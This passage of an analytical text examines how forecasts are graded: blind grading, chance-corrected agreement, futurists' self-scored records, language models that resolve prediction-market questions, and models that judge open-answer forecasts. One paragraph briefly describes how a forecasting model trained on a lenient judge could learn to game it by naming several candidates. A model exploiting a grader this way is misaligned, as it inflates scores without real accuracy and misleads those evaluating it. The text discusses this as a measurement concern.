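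The remedy is *blind grading*, in which the people who make each judgment don't have the information that could sway it. Lehner and colleagues divided the work into separate jobs:

1. Extract every unconditional forecast from a document, in wording close to the original, however vague.
2. Give the document to several readers, who write down the probability it implies for each event, regardless of what they believe themselves. Average their answers.
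3. Rewrite the events in the past tense and remove any sign of whether the document expected them to happen. Give this list to other people, who research what happened without seeing the forecast.
4. Score the averaged probabilities against those outcomes.

The third step is blind, but the second is blind only if the readers work before the events. Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine documents from Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified National Intelligence Estimates. For 11 of these 14 documents, the readers worked years afterwards and could have known the outcomes.

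To check whether hindsight had made these 11 documents look more accurate, Lehner and colleagues compared them with three 2011 Stratfor forecasts that the readers had interpreted near the start of the year. The older documents looked slightly less accurate, with an average gap between probability and outcome of 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the newer ones. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of inflated accuracy.

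This is a weak test because the two sets contain different forecasts. One of the newer documents, on Sudan, contained 16 of the 52 forecasts and had an average gap of only 0.10, mostly because readers gave very low probabilities to events that didn't happen. Without it, the gap for the newer documents would be about 0.40, a little worse than for the older ones. A better test would give the same document to two groups of readers, one before the events and one after.

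### How much do graders agree?

The 14 documents contained 237 forecast events. When two people both gave a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because two people who guessed "true" for most items would also agree fairly often.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let $P_o$ be the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected if each grader gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Then

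$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Of the events with a verdict, 115 were true and 72 false, or 61.5% and 38.5%. If both graders used those proportions, chance agreement would be

$$P_e = 0.615^2 + 0.385^2 = 0.526$$

and so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.79 - 0.526}{1 - 0.526} = 0.56$$

The graders therefore achieved a bit more than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The same 79% agreement would be much worse if both graders had called 90% of events true, because they would then agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about −0.17.

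Kappa measures agreement between graders, so it can't detect a bias they share, such as favouring famous forecasters. Blinding graders to the forecasters' identities guards against this bias, so a grading exercise needs both kappa and blinding.

Lehner and colleagues were lenient in assigning outcomes, accepting one grader's opinion when the other didn't know. They still had no outcome for 50 events, or 21%, about the same share that Mandel and Barnes had to leave out of the Canadian intelligence forecasts. The sentence in the Iraq estimate about Turkey eliminating a Kurdish safe haven was ambiguous in both its probability and its outcome. Three readers took it to imply 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two outcome graders gave opposite verdicts.

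Using the 79% agreement rate, the researchers estimated that each grader was right about 88% of the time, and adjusted the results for the expected mistakes. The effect was small, raising the estimated share of events that came true from 80% to 84% among those that readers had put at about 90%. The adjustment assumes that graders' mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions.

The average gap between probability and outcome in the documents was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for always saying 50%, but their calibration was good, with stated probabilities and actual frequencies differing by about 0.11. Lehner and colleagues trusted calibration more, because writers of short documents leave out easy calls and focus on events they think are likely but not certain. Someone who reveals only their 75% forecasts will have an average gap of 0.375 even if every probability is exactly right.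 Report writers therefore affect the score by choosing which forecasts to include before any grader sees them.

### Whose probability is it?

When readers assign probabilities to vague forecasts, the numbers may reflect the reader's judgment rather than the author's. In the 2012 study, the three people who read all 14 documents were fairly consistent. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely several people's ratings of the same items match, was 0.70 over the 201 events they had all rated. It was 0.62 for the six people who read the two intelligence estimates. Some readers gave systematically higher probabilities than others, and the two furthest apart averaged 0.71 and 0.62.

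Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, applied the method to 99 forecasts from 41 reports that US intelligence analysts had published between 2012 and 2014. They also posted the forecasts as questions on a prediction market open only to the intelligence community. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports rated the forecasts, with only one to four of them covering each question. They gave their own probability for the question, then read the report and gave the probability it implied. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market, so the market looked clearly better.

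The set included 28 deliberately fuzzy questions, which kept phrases such as "seek to confront" from the reports and had no resolution criteria. The market's administrators resolved all 28 at their own discretion. The market's advantage was similar on fuzzy questions (0.127) and precise ones (0.107), so the administrators' rulings don't explain the overall result.

Mandel (2019), in a commentary on the study whose title begins *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers could not have put their own forecasts out of mind minutes after writing them down. Across 258 pairs of forecasts, the readers' own probabilities correlated at 0.52 with those they attributed to the reports. Their mean Brier scores on the two sets correlated at 0.98, though that is based on only five people. Mandel argued that the study had really compared the market with five analysts working outside it. The readers' own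 first forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with mean Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. The probabilities they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252.

Lehner and Stastny (2019) pointed out in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events will be correlated even without bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies the forecasts from a weather site will produce two similar lists, because both are higher in summer. To isolate bias, they compared each reader's own forecasts with the numbers that other readers had taken from the reports, since one person's beliefs can't bias another's reading. That correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets of numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations is about 0.12, so they attributed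 roughly 12% of the variation in the readers' numbers to bias.

The reply answers the charge that the readers were mostly reporting their own views. It also weakens the 0.98 figure, because the readers covered different questions, and anyone who was given a hard set would score badly on both kinds of forecast. But the readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the highest and lowest numbers were at least 50 points apart.

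In a rough model with two to four readers per question, differences this large would occur about as often as they did if each reader's number were scattered around the report's meaning with a standard deviation of 25 points. Scatter that is unrelated to the outcome adds its variance, here 0.25² or 0.0625, to the expected Brier score. Readers' noise alone could therefore account for almost all of the 0.064 difference between the reports and the market when each reader is scored separately. Averaging the readers before scoring should remove more than half of this noise, but Stastny and Lehner found substantively the same results either way, so the market's lead was probably at least partly real.

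Lehner and Stastny also rejected the idea that each report has a correct probability for readers to recover. The analysts may have meant only "fair chance", with no number in mind. On this view, the study measured how readers understood the reports. Measuring this is useful if the aim is to help people who use intelligence, but it can't show how good the analysts' judgment was. A grader who wants to assess the analysts has to ask them for numbers before the event.

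### Futurists' report cards

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological change, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 with a list of predictions for 2009. In a 2010 report, he graded 147 of them, rating 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 "partially correct" and 3 "wrong". Counting the first two groups as correct gives 127 out of 147, or 86%. In an earlier tally for 2009, he had counted 102 of 108 predictions, or 94%, as right.

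"Essentially correct" meant that a prediction was likely to come true within a few years of 2009, so the rule already allowed for errors in timing. Extra time helps even a forecaster with no skill. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, it has a 40% chance of happening within ten years and a 49% chance within 13.

Loose definitions also help forecasters defend their predictions. Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2009, but the fastest machine that year managed less than two. He answered critics by counting all of Google's computers as one supercomputer.

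In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong published an outside grading of the 2009 predictions. He split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, did the same.

| Grader | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
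| Armstrong, on ten random predictions | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Second group | 30% | 57% | 13% |

The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points on the same book, so the choice of grader mattered a great deal, but both were far from Kurzweil's 86%. The volunteers knew whose predictions they were marking, and people who volunteer for such a task may already have opinions about the author. Agreement among them also needs correcting for chance, since two people who gave verdicts at random in the proportions of the first group would agree about 40% of the time.

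Kurzweil could still be a good forecaster even on the lowest of these figures. Many of the statements described specific changes that most people in 1999 would have thought unlikely, and getting 30% of such predictions right could be impressive. The share that came true measures accuracy only when combined with how likely each prediction seemed when it was made. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which Armstrong had 34 volunteers mark in 2020, did much worse, with more than half of the verdicts plainly "false".

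In 2022 the research consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It put ambiguous predictions and near misses in a separate category and excluded them from the denominator of its headline rate. The last two columns give the rate if they all count as wrong and if they all count as right.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | All counted wrong | All counted right |
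|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Heinlein comes last under every scoring rule that treats the writers alike. Asimov and Clarke swap ranks if the unclear cases count as right, because 21% of Asimov's predictions were unclear, compared with 15% of Clarke's. Putting vague predictions and near misses in one category also loses information, because a vague prediction has no definite outcome, while a near miss was clear enough for the grader to see that it narrowly failed.

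The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, recently dealt with near misses more systematically when assessing its own predictions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development over the following years. Early in 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

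When a forecaster says that only the timing was off, grading by pace measures how far off it was by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. Suppose a scenario has a test score rising from 40 to 80 by December, and it reaches 66. A grader with a strict deadline records a miss, and a generous one calls it nearly right. Grading by pace gives 26/40, or 65%. The pace exceeds 100% when progress beats the forecast. This method works only for quantities with a known starting point. The graders who used it also had to choose which measures to include and how to combine them, and they graded the qualitative predictions themselves, knowing both the forecasts and the outcomes.

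## Language models as resolvers

Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve questions by hand, with help from AI tools. Each question took 13 minutes on average, and the slowest took 55. At that rate, their full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. A *model resolver*, which is a language model that looks up evidence and decides how a question turned out, makes it practical to score thousands of questions, but forecasters are then scored against its answers even when those answers are wrong.

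### From criteria to ruling

For example, a language model might have to resolve whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 exceeded 0.6%. It reads the criteria and must identify that only the first estimate from the Office for National Statistics counts. It then searches the web, where by October it would find both the original 0.4% and the revised 0.5%. It must ignore the revised figure and any article that quotes it, compare 0.4% with 0.6%, and record No. If there is little evidence, or several models give different answers, the system can wait or pass the question to another model or a person.

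UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, built a bot to resolve questions. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) describes three modules: one sorts incoming questions, a second searches the web or runs code to produce an answer, and a third checks the answer and can reject it or hold it back. An earlier prototype was right only about 60% of the time, largely because it couldn't reliably find current information. The newer bot was right about 95% of the time excluding early and ambiguous cases, and about 78% of the time including them. When UMA published these figures, the bot was running alongside the real system without submitting its answers.

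In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, the blockchain company Chainlink describes running a similar test on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with more than $100,000 in trading. Kota (2026) reports in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that the resolver was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. Kota advises caution because heavily traded markets get plenty of press coverage and the model may have known some outcomes from its training data.

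### FutureSearch's 1,499 questions

The most detailed test comes from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, who tested their own system. They started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents cut the drafts to 1,499, keeping only questions with the top ratings for quality and clarity and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could resolve them later.

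The error rate applies only to questions that a model had already picked as easy for a model to resolve, so the same resolver would probably do worse on questions that people wrote for other purposes.

Outside forecasters rated a sample of 149 generated questions. Bosse and colleagues report that the forecasters accepted 122 (75.2%), called 25 trivial or uninteresting (16.8%) and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed (8.1%). Those counts add up to 159. The 122 is probably a misprint for 112, which fits both the total and the percentages.

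Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions in January 2026 using three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of which had different instructions. The three disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. When the Gemini agents had a majority answer, Opus agreed with it 74% of the time. In the final record, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No and 5 were annulled. Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none.

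Even the two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, which implies an average error rate of at least 2.3% if each question had a right answer. The agent with different instructions disagreed with each of the others on 100 to 102 questions.

The expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, and the system's answer differed on four. The system had resolved one question as Yes that should have been No, one as No that should have been Yes, and two as Yes or No that should have been annulled. The expert annulled three questions, one of which the system had also annulled.

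To turn such small counts into rates, Bosse and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate that treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand. In practice this adds one imaginary case of each kind to the sample:

| | Count in 100 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 4 | 5/102 = 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Questions that needed annulling | 3 | 4/102 = 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
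| Reversed outcomes only | 2 | 3/102 = 2.9% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The last row uses the paper's method on a count the paper did not treat separately. If 3.9% of the whole set needed annulling, that would be about 58 questions, and the bottom of the interval would be 16. The system annulled five, so the record almost certainly contains some Yes or No answers that the criteria couldn't support.

All of this depends on one person's AI-assisted rulings. If the expert and the resolver trusted the same misleading source, their shared mistake would not be among the four.

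Bosse and colleagues also used the outcomes to score five forecasting models. The models based their forecasts on research that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had done in October 2025, while the questions were still open.

| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
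| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

The ranking looks very stable, since Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamples of the questions. But every resample reused the same recorded outcomes, so this test can't detect problems with them.

There is some reason to check for a bias toward Gemini 3 Pro, because it was both the main resolver and the best forecaster. If it tends to misread certain situations, it could make the same mistake in both roles and get a better score as a result. Suppose its forecast and GPT-5's differ by 20 points on a question. Reversing the outcome then changes the gap between their squared errors by 2 × 0.20 = 0.4. To produce the whole 0.015 lead, about 56 outcomes would have to be wrong in Gemini's favour. The estimated error rate of 2.9% implies only about 44 wrong outcomes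 in total, and the two that the expert found went in opposite directions. Shared mistakes may have widened Gemini's lead, but it would probably have led without them.

Resolution errors matter more when the difference between forecasters is smaller. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), reports that its 1,417 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. By the same arithmetic, reversing the outcomes of 14 questions, or 1% of the set, would produce a difference of that size if every reversal favoured the same forecaster. The third edition of the benchmark has 1,907 questions, and FutureSearch again automated writing and resolving them.

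### Votes and debates

FutureSearch's system relies on the idea that several models will catch each other's mistakes. Kota tested this directly on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi that had already resolved. Three models from different developers got the same evidence for each question, up to ten web sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. Each gave an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. (Kota's text names the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano and the results tables name it as GPT-4o.)

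| Method | Share matching Kalshi's outcome |
|---|---|
| Always No | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.2% |
| OpenAI's model | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.1% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by only about 12 questions out of 1,189. Many of those questions shared a market with others. On the 703 distinct markets, the weighted vote was right 81.9% of the time, with an interval of 78.9% to 84.6%.

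If the three models had made independent mistakes, voting would have done much better. With each right 82% of the time, a majority would be right with probability

$$0.82^3 + 3 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.18 = 0.914$$

The models instead tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all the models would have been wrong on about 7 questions. Kota's figures imply that they were all wrong on 114, more than half of the 203 questions that the majority got wrong. No weighting of the votes could have corrected those 114 errors, because no model gave the right answer.

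In one example, three models from different makers were asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. They all had the same sources, which implied cuts of about $825 billion but did not confirm that the bill had been signed. All three cautiously answered No for that reason, but the correct answer was Yes.

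In the debate, each model read the other two models' arguments and could change its answer. The counts don't support Kota's explanation for the poor result, which is that confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. Models changed 45 individual answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two, while the final accuracy fell by about 80 questions. The debating models were already doing worse before they read each other's arguments. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the voting experiment. Something else must have differed between the two setups, perhaps the wording of the instructions.

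The experiment shows that debate did not help on hard questions. The final answer was right 57% of the time when the models disagreed at first and then reached a consensus, and 53% of the time when they never agreed.

The weighted vote's accuracy also varied by subject. It was right on 93% of sports questions, 79% of political questions, 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions, though there were only 50 company questions. A track record that relied on this resolver would be fairly reliable for a sports forecaster but close to meaningless for someone who forecasts corporate events.

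### Agreement with a ruling

Kota treats Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers, but a resolver that matches a platform's rulings may be copying its mistakes. This risk is small for a football score but can be large for a disputed market. For example, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) leaves out a Kalshi market because its outcome depended on which of several AI leaderboards the exchange chose to consult. A model that picked another leaderboard would be marked wrong, even though the rules didn't specify which one to use.

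In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later settled. They asked five models with web access to resolve each market three times and took the majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
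| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top two models differ by a single market. The last row shows that consistency is a poor guide to quality, since the model with the lowest agreement gave more consistent answers than GPT-4o.

Wen and colleagues conclude that models could help settle disputes. The models' agreement with UMA is impressive, but two features of the test probably raised it. Although the models were told to use only information from before UMA's decision, a web search could still have turned up the result. Many of the disputes were probably also easy, because most disputes are about proposals made too early, and the answer may be obvious by the time a model looks it up.

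The best model agreed with UMA on 89.6% of these markets, but its accuracy depends on how often UMA was right and how many of UMA's mistakes the model shared. If UMA got 95% of the markets right, and Yes and No were the only possible answers, the model's accuracy could range from 84.6% (89.6 − 5), if it agreed with all of UMA's mistakes, to 94.6% (89.6 + 5), if it agreed with none. In the market about Ukraine's minerals, token holders ruled Yes against the public evidence, so a model that followed the evidence would have been marked wrong.

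Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. They gave four models only the rules and dates of 549 disputed markets and 549 others, along with twelve worked examples. Claude was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek 54%, Qwen 47% and GPT-4o 40%, where guessing would average 50%. The researchers infer that clear wording is not decisive and that disputes mostly come from events, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation.

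The inference goes too far. According to UMA, more than 80% of disputes are about proposals made too early, which has little to do with how clear the question is. A test of whether models can spot ambiguity would have to exclude those disputes. GPT-4o's score is also too far below 50% on 1,098 markets to be bad luck. Reversing its answers would have scored 60%, better than any of the four models, so the rules and dates contain some information about which markets people will dispute.

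### Which way the errors lean

Errors that favour one answer distort comparisons of forecasters more than random errors do, so the direction of the errors matters as much as their rate. Model resolvers have at least two biases, and the evidence is much stronger for one of them.

There is good evidence that language models are reluctant to annul questions. In FutureSearch's study, the Gemini agents annulled none, although the hand check suggests that dozens should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow that source. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any new road safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini read the page as it stood in January, found a "last updated" date within the period and ruled on that basis. Under one prompt, Opus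 concluded that it couldn't verify the answer, and under another it found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

The instructions may have contributed as well. The version that Bosse and colleagues published tells the model to resolve the question "to YES or NO" and to interpret the criteria extremely literally. It mentions annulment only as something a losing bettor might push for and as a possible weakness in the model's argument, and doesn't offer it as an answer. A model given that option might annul questions more often. The rest of the design is sensible. The model must list every search it ran and justify its answer well enough to convince someone who has just lost money on the question, which helps a person find mistakes faster.

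The second leaning is to treat silence as No. Let $q$ be the chance that the event happened and $h$ the chance that a search would find a report of it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the event happened anyway is

$$\frac{q(1-h)}{q(1-h) + (1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 30%, a resolver that records No will be wrong 0.4% of the time if reports are almost certain to turn up ($h$ = 99%), and 18% of the time if they turn up half the time. Bosse and colleagues give a US attack on Greenland as an example of the first kind, and a question on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list as an example of the second. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong because they found no news about it, but the answer was in a database that someone has to search. Current agents often have trouble with search forms, pages that load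 data only after a click, and long PDF documents.

In all four failures that Kota describes in detail for the voting system, the models ruled No when the answer was Yes. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed a threshold before January 2026. The search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models ruled No because no source reported the crossing. In another case, the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, but the models had only lists of hosts that left him out. Kota picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't measure how often this error happens.

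The hand check of FutureSearch's questions found no such lean, with one error in each direction. The five forecasting models gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of questions resolved Yes. Either the models expected too many events or the resolver missed some. The expert found one missed event in a sample that should contain about 30 real ones. Correcting for such misses would raise the Yes rate by only about a percentage point, so most of the gap probably comes from the models' forecasts being too high. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions rarely do what they have announced within three months. A resolver that missed events would also produce mostly Nos on such questions, so only a check against the sources can show whether the events failed to happen or the resolver missed them.

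A resolver's bias can also pass to models trained on its outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash resolve 5,620 questions and used the outcomes to train and test a forecasting model. They describe the resolver's errors as noise that the forecaster cannot influence, since the resolver never saw the forecasts, but a forecaster can still learn a consistent bias. If the resolver missed a fifth of the events that happened, a model trained on its outcomes would learn to forecast 24% when the true chance was 30%, and would score better for it on test questions from the same resolver.

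Training improved the Brier score by 19% on 500 test questions labelled by the same resolver and by 27% on 293 questions with outcomes from Metaculus. If the model had mostly learned the resolver's habits, it should have improved more on the questions the resolver labelled, so the results suggest that this was not the main effect of training.

Turtel and colleagues also discarded every question that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same procedure for 8,041 questions. Discarding these questions lowers the error rate but introduces a selection effect, because training and testing then cover only events that are clearly documented online.

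### Passing uncertain questions to people

A record keeper can send doubtful questions to a person instead of discarding them. Kota's results show how much this could help. When all three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority was right 57.8% of the time. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, but only when the models agreed. Unanimous answers with an average confidence above 0.91 covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.9% of the time, compared with 75.4% for unanimous answers below that level.

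The table compares three policies using these figures. It assumes that people always reach Kalshi's answer and take 13 minutes per question, the time FutureSearch's expert took on a different set of questions.

| Policy | Questions for people | Hours of work | Errors left | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models decide everything | 0 | 0 | 203 | 82.9% |
| People decide when the models split | 211 | 46 | 114 | 90.4% |
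| People also decide unanimous answers with low confidence | 626 | 136 | 12 | 99.0% |

Sending only the split votes to people catches fewer than half of the errors, because the models were often wrong together. The last policy is far more accurate, but people would do more than half of the work. Kota set the 0.91 threshold at the middle of the same data used to measure accuracy, so new questions might give a somewhat different result. Better models should leave fewer questions for people to resolve. FutureSearch's agents split half as often as Kota's did, though their questions may have been easier.

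It would be sensible to hide the models' answer until the reviewer has decided, because a wrong answer usually comes with a fluent argument and a list of sources, and a busy reviewer may simply accept it. Splitting the work this way also leaves the confident answers unchecked, including the 12 wrong ones in the table.

UMA describes its policy as "AI proposes and humans decide", and anyone can dispute the bot's proposal. A weakness is that people may have little reason to challenge the bot when it is wrong, and UMA itself raises how to motivate them as an open question. The problem is worst in small markets, where a dispute is least likely to be worth the bond.

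An audit can estimate the remaining errors without sampling all questions at the same rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies exam-style questions rather than forecasts, finds that the confidence models report is miscalibrated but still useful for dividing answers into groups. People then check a random sample from every group, which keeps the estimate of overall accuracy nearly unbiased.

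By Kota's figures, checking a simple random sample of 200 of the 1,189 answers would estimate the error rate with a standard error of 2.7 points. Dividing the 200 checks optimally would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points. About 44 checks would go to the confident unanimous answers, where errors are rare, and 156 to the rest. A simple random sample would need about 290 checks to do as well.

A resolver can make its answers easier to check by saving its evidence. For the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built in autumn 2026, agents took each outcome from an official source specified in the question, read every numerical result twice, and saved the link, a quotation and the steps that led to the answer. A reviewer then only has to confirm that the quotation is on the page and that the steps follow from the criteria, instead of repeating the search. The method works better for scheduled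 statistics and company earnings, which are published whatever the result, than for events that may leave no record.

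## Language models as judges in AI forecasting benchmarks

Even after an official source has settled how a question turned out, it may not be clear whether a forecast was right. A program can score a probability for a yes-or-no question, but if an AI system answers "Who will be the next prime minister?" with a name, someone has to decide whether that name matches the one on record. Benchmark builders usually give this job to a *model judge*, a language model that compares the written answer with the known outcome.

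*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenForesight, a set of open-answer forecasting questions built from news articles. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The forecaster gives one short answer and the probability that it is right. Guessing scores much lower on such a question than on one with only two possible answers.

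### When does an answer match?

Comparing the text letter by letter doesn't work. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give the example of a recorded answer of "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a forecaster who writes "the FBI". A language model handles this easily, but other answers are borderline:

| Recorded answer | Forecaster's answer | Problem |
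|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko | Svyrydenko | Identifies the right person, but the criteria ask for the full name as parliament gives it |
| Yulia Svyrydenko | Svyrydenko or Shmyhal | Contains the right name and a wrong one |
| 15 July | Mid-July | Covers the right date and several others |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia | Half of the answer |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia, Sasha and Susan | The whole answer and a mistake |

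The last two rows come from the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which tell the judge to mark both answers wrong. The other rows are cases that OpenForesight's questions could produce.

The judge's verdict has a large effect on the score. Chandak and colleagues award $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the forecaster's stated probability. Higher scores are better, and an answer given a probability of zero scores 0. A mistaken verdict changes the score by $2q$, which is a whole point for an answer given at 50%, on a scale from −1 to 1. By contrast, reversing the outcome of a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question leaves its Brier score unchanged.

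If the judge will accept the answer with probability $c$, the expected score is

$$c\,(2q-q^2) - (1-c)\,q^2 = 2cq - q^2$$

which is highest when $q=c$, where it equals $c^2$. Suppose a forecaster gives Svyrydenko a 40% chance and the outgoing prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, 35%. Naming Svyrydenko has an expected score of 0.16. If the judge also accepts "Svyrydenko or Shmyhal", that answer has an expected score of 0.75², or 0.56. A lenient judge therefore rewards forecasters for refusing to choose, and an AI system that trains on the judge's verdicts could learn to exploit this. Chandak and colleagues used one judge for training, Qwen3-4B, and another for testing, Llama 4 Scout, so a trick that worked only on the training judge would not raise the test score.

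Even a judge that applies the recorded answer perfectly can reject a correct forecast if that answer is too narrow. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff in a trade announcement by 30 July 2025, and the recorded answer was India. The starting model answered South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. The White House had announced a 25% tariff on South Korean goods on 7 July, so South Korea fit the question's wording. Accepting it would have raised the score to 0.98.

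### How often judges agree with people

Language models judge answers much more accurately when they are given the correct one. Before building OpenForesight, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested judges on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. DeepSeek V3 had an agreement score (Scott's pi, which corrects for chance) of 0.72 when it had to work out for itself whether an answer was right, and 0.98 when it only had to compare the answer with the correct one. When leading models judged answers on two other exams without a reference answer, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

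When given a reference answer, recent models agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. But the researchers had first removed more than half of the exam questions, keeping those specific enough to have a single right answer. They also didn't test vague answers or several answers at once, so their result is weak evidence about the borderline cases in the table.

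The best evidence on forecasts comes from OpenForesight. Its training and test judges agreed on about 97% of answers. The researchers also graded answers to 207 questions by hand and agreed with the judges more than 95% of the time. At least one judge must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so their average error rate is at least 1.5%.

Judges on other tasks did slightly worse. They agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items in *ListQA* (2026) and on 92.7% of 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three judges agreed with the majority of human graders on 92% to 93% of 60 explanations of forecasts.

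The rate at which a judge agrees with people is more informative alongside the rate at which people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, two people agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks, while the judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), the judge agreed with people 95.8% of the time, and people agreed with each other 93.7% of the time. But the people in that study could see the judge's verdict and only had to say whether it was right, which probably raised the agreement.

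Judges are much less reliable when they grade the quality of a forecast instead of matching it to an outcome. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) had a judge and three people score written scientific forecasts from 0 to 10 under the same rubric. Across 60 examples, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones was only 0.34, which means the judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the human ones. The judge was more generous by 0.26 points on average, but on a single forecast it could be anywhere from 1.65 points harsher to 2.17 points more generous. The paper's description of this agreement as practically meaningful is too favorable, given the low correlation.

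### Strict judges and lenient judges

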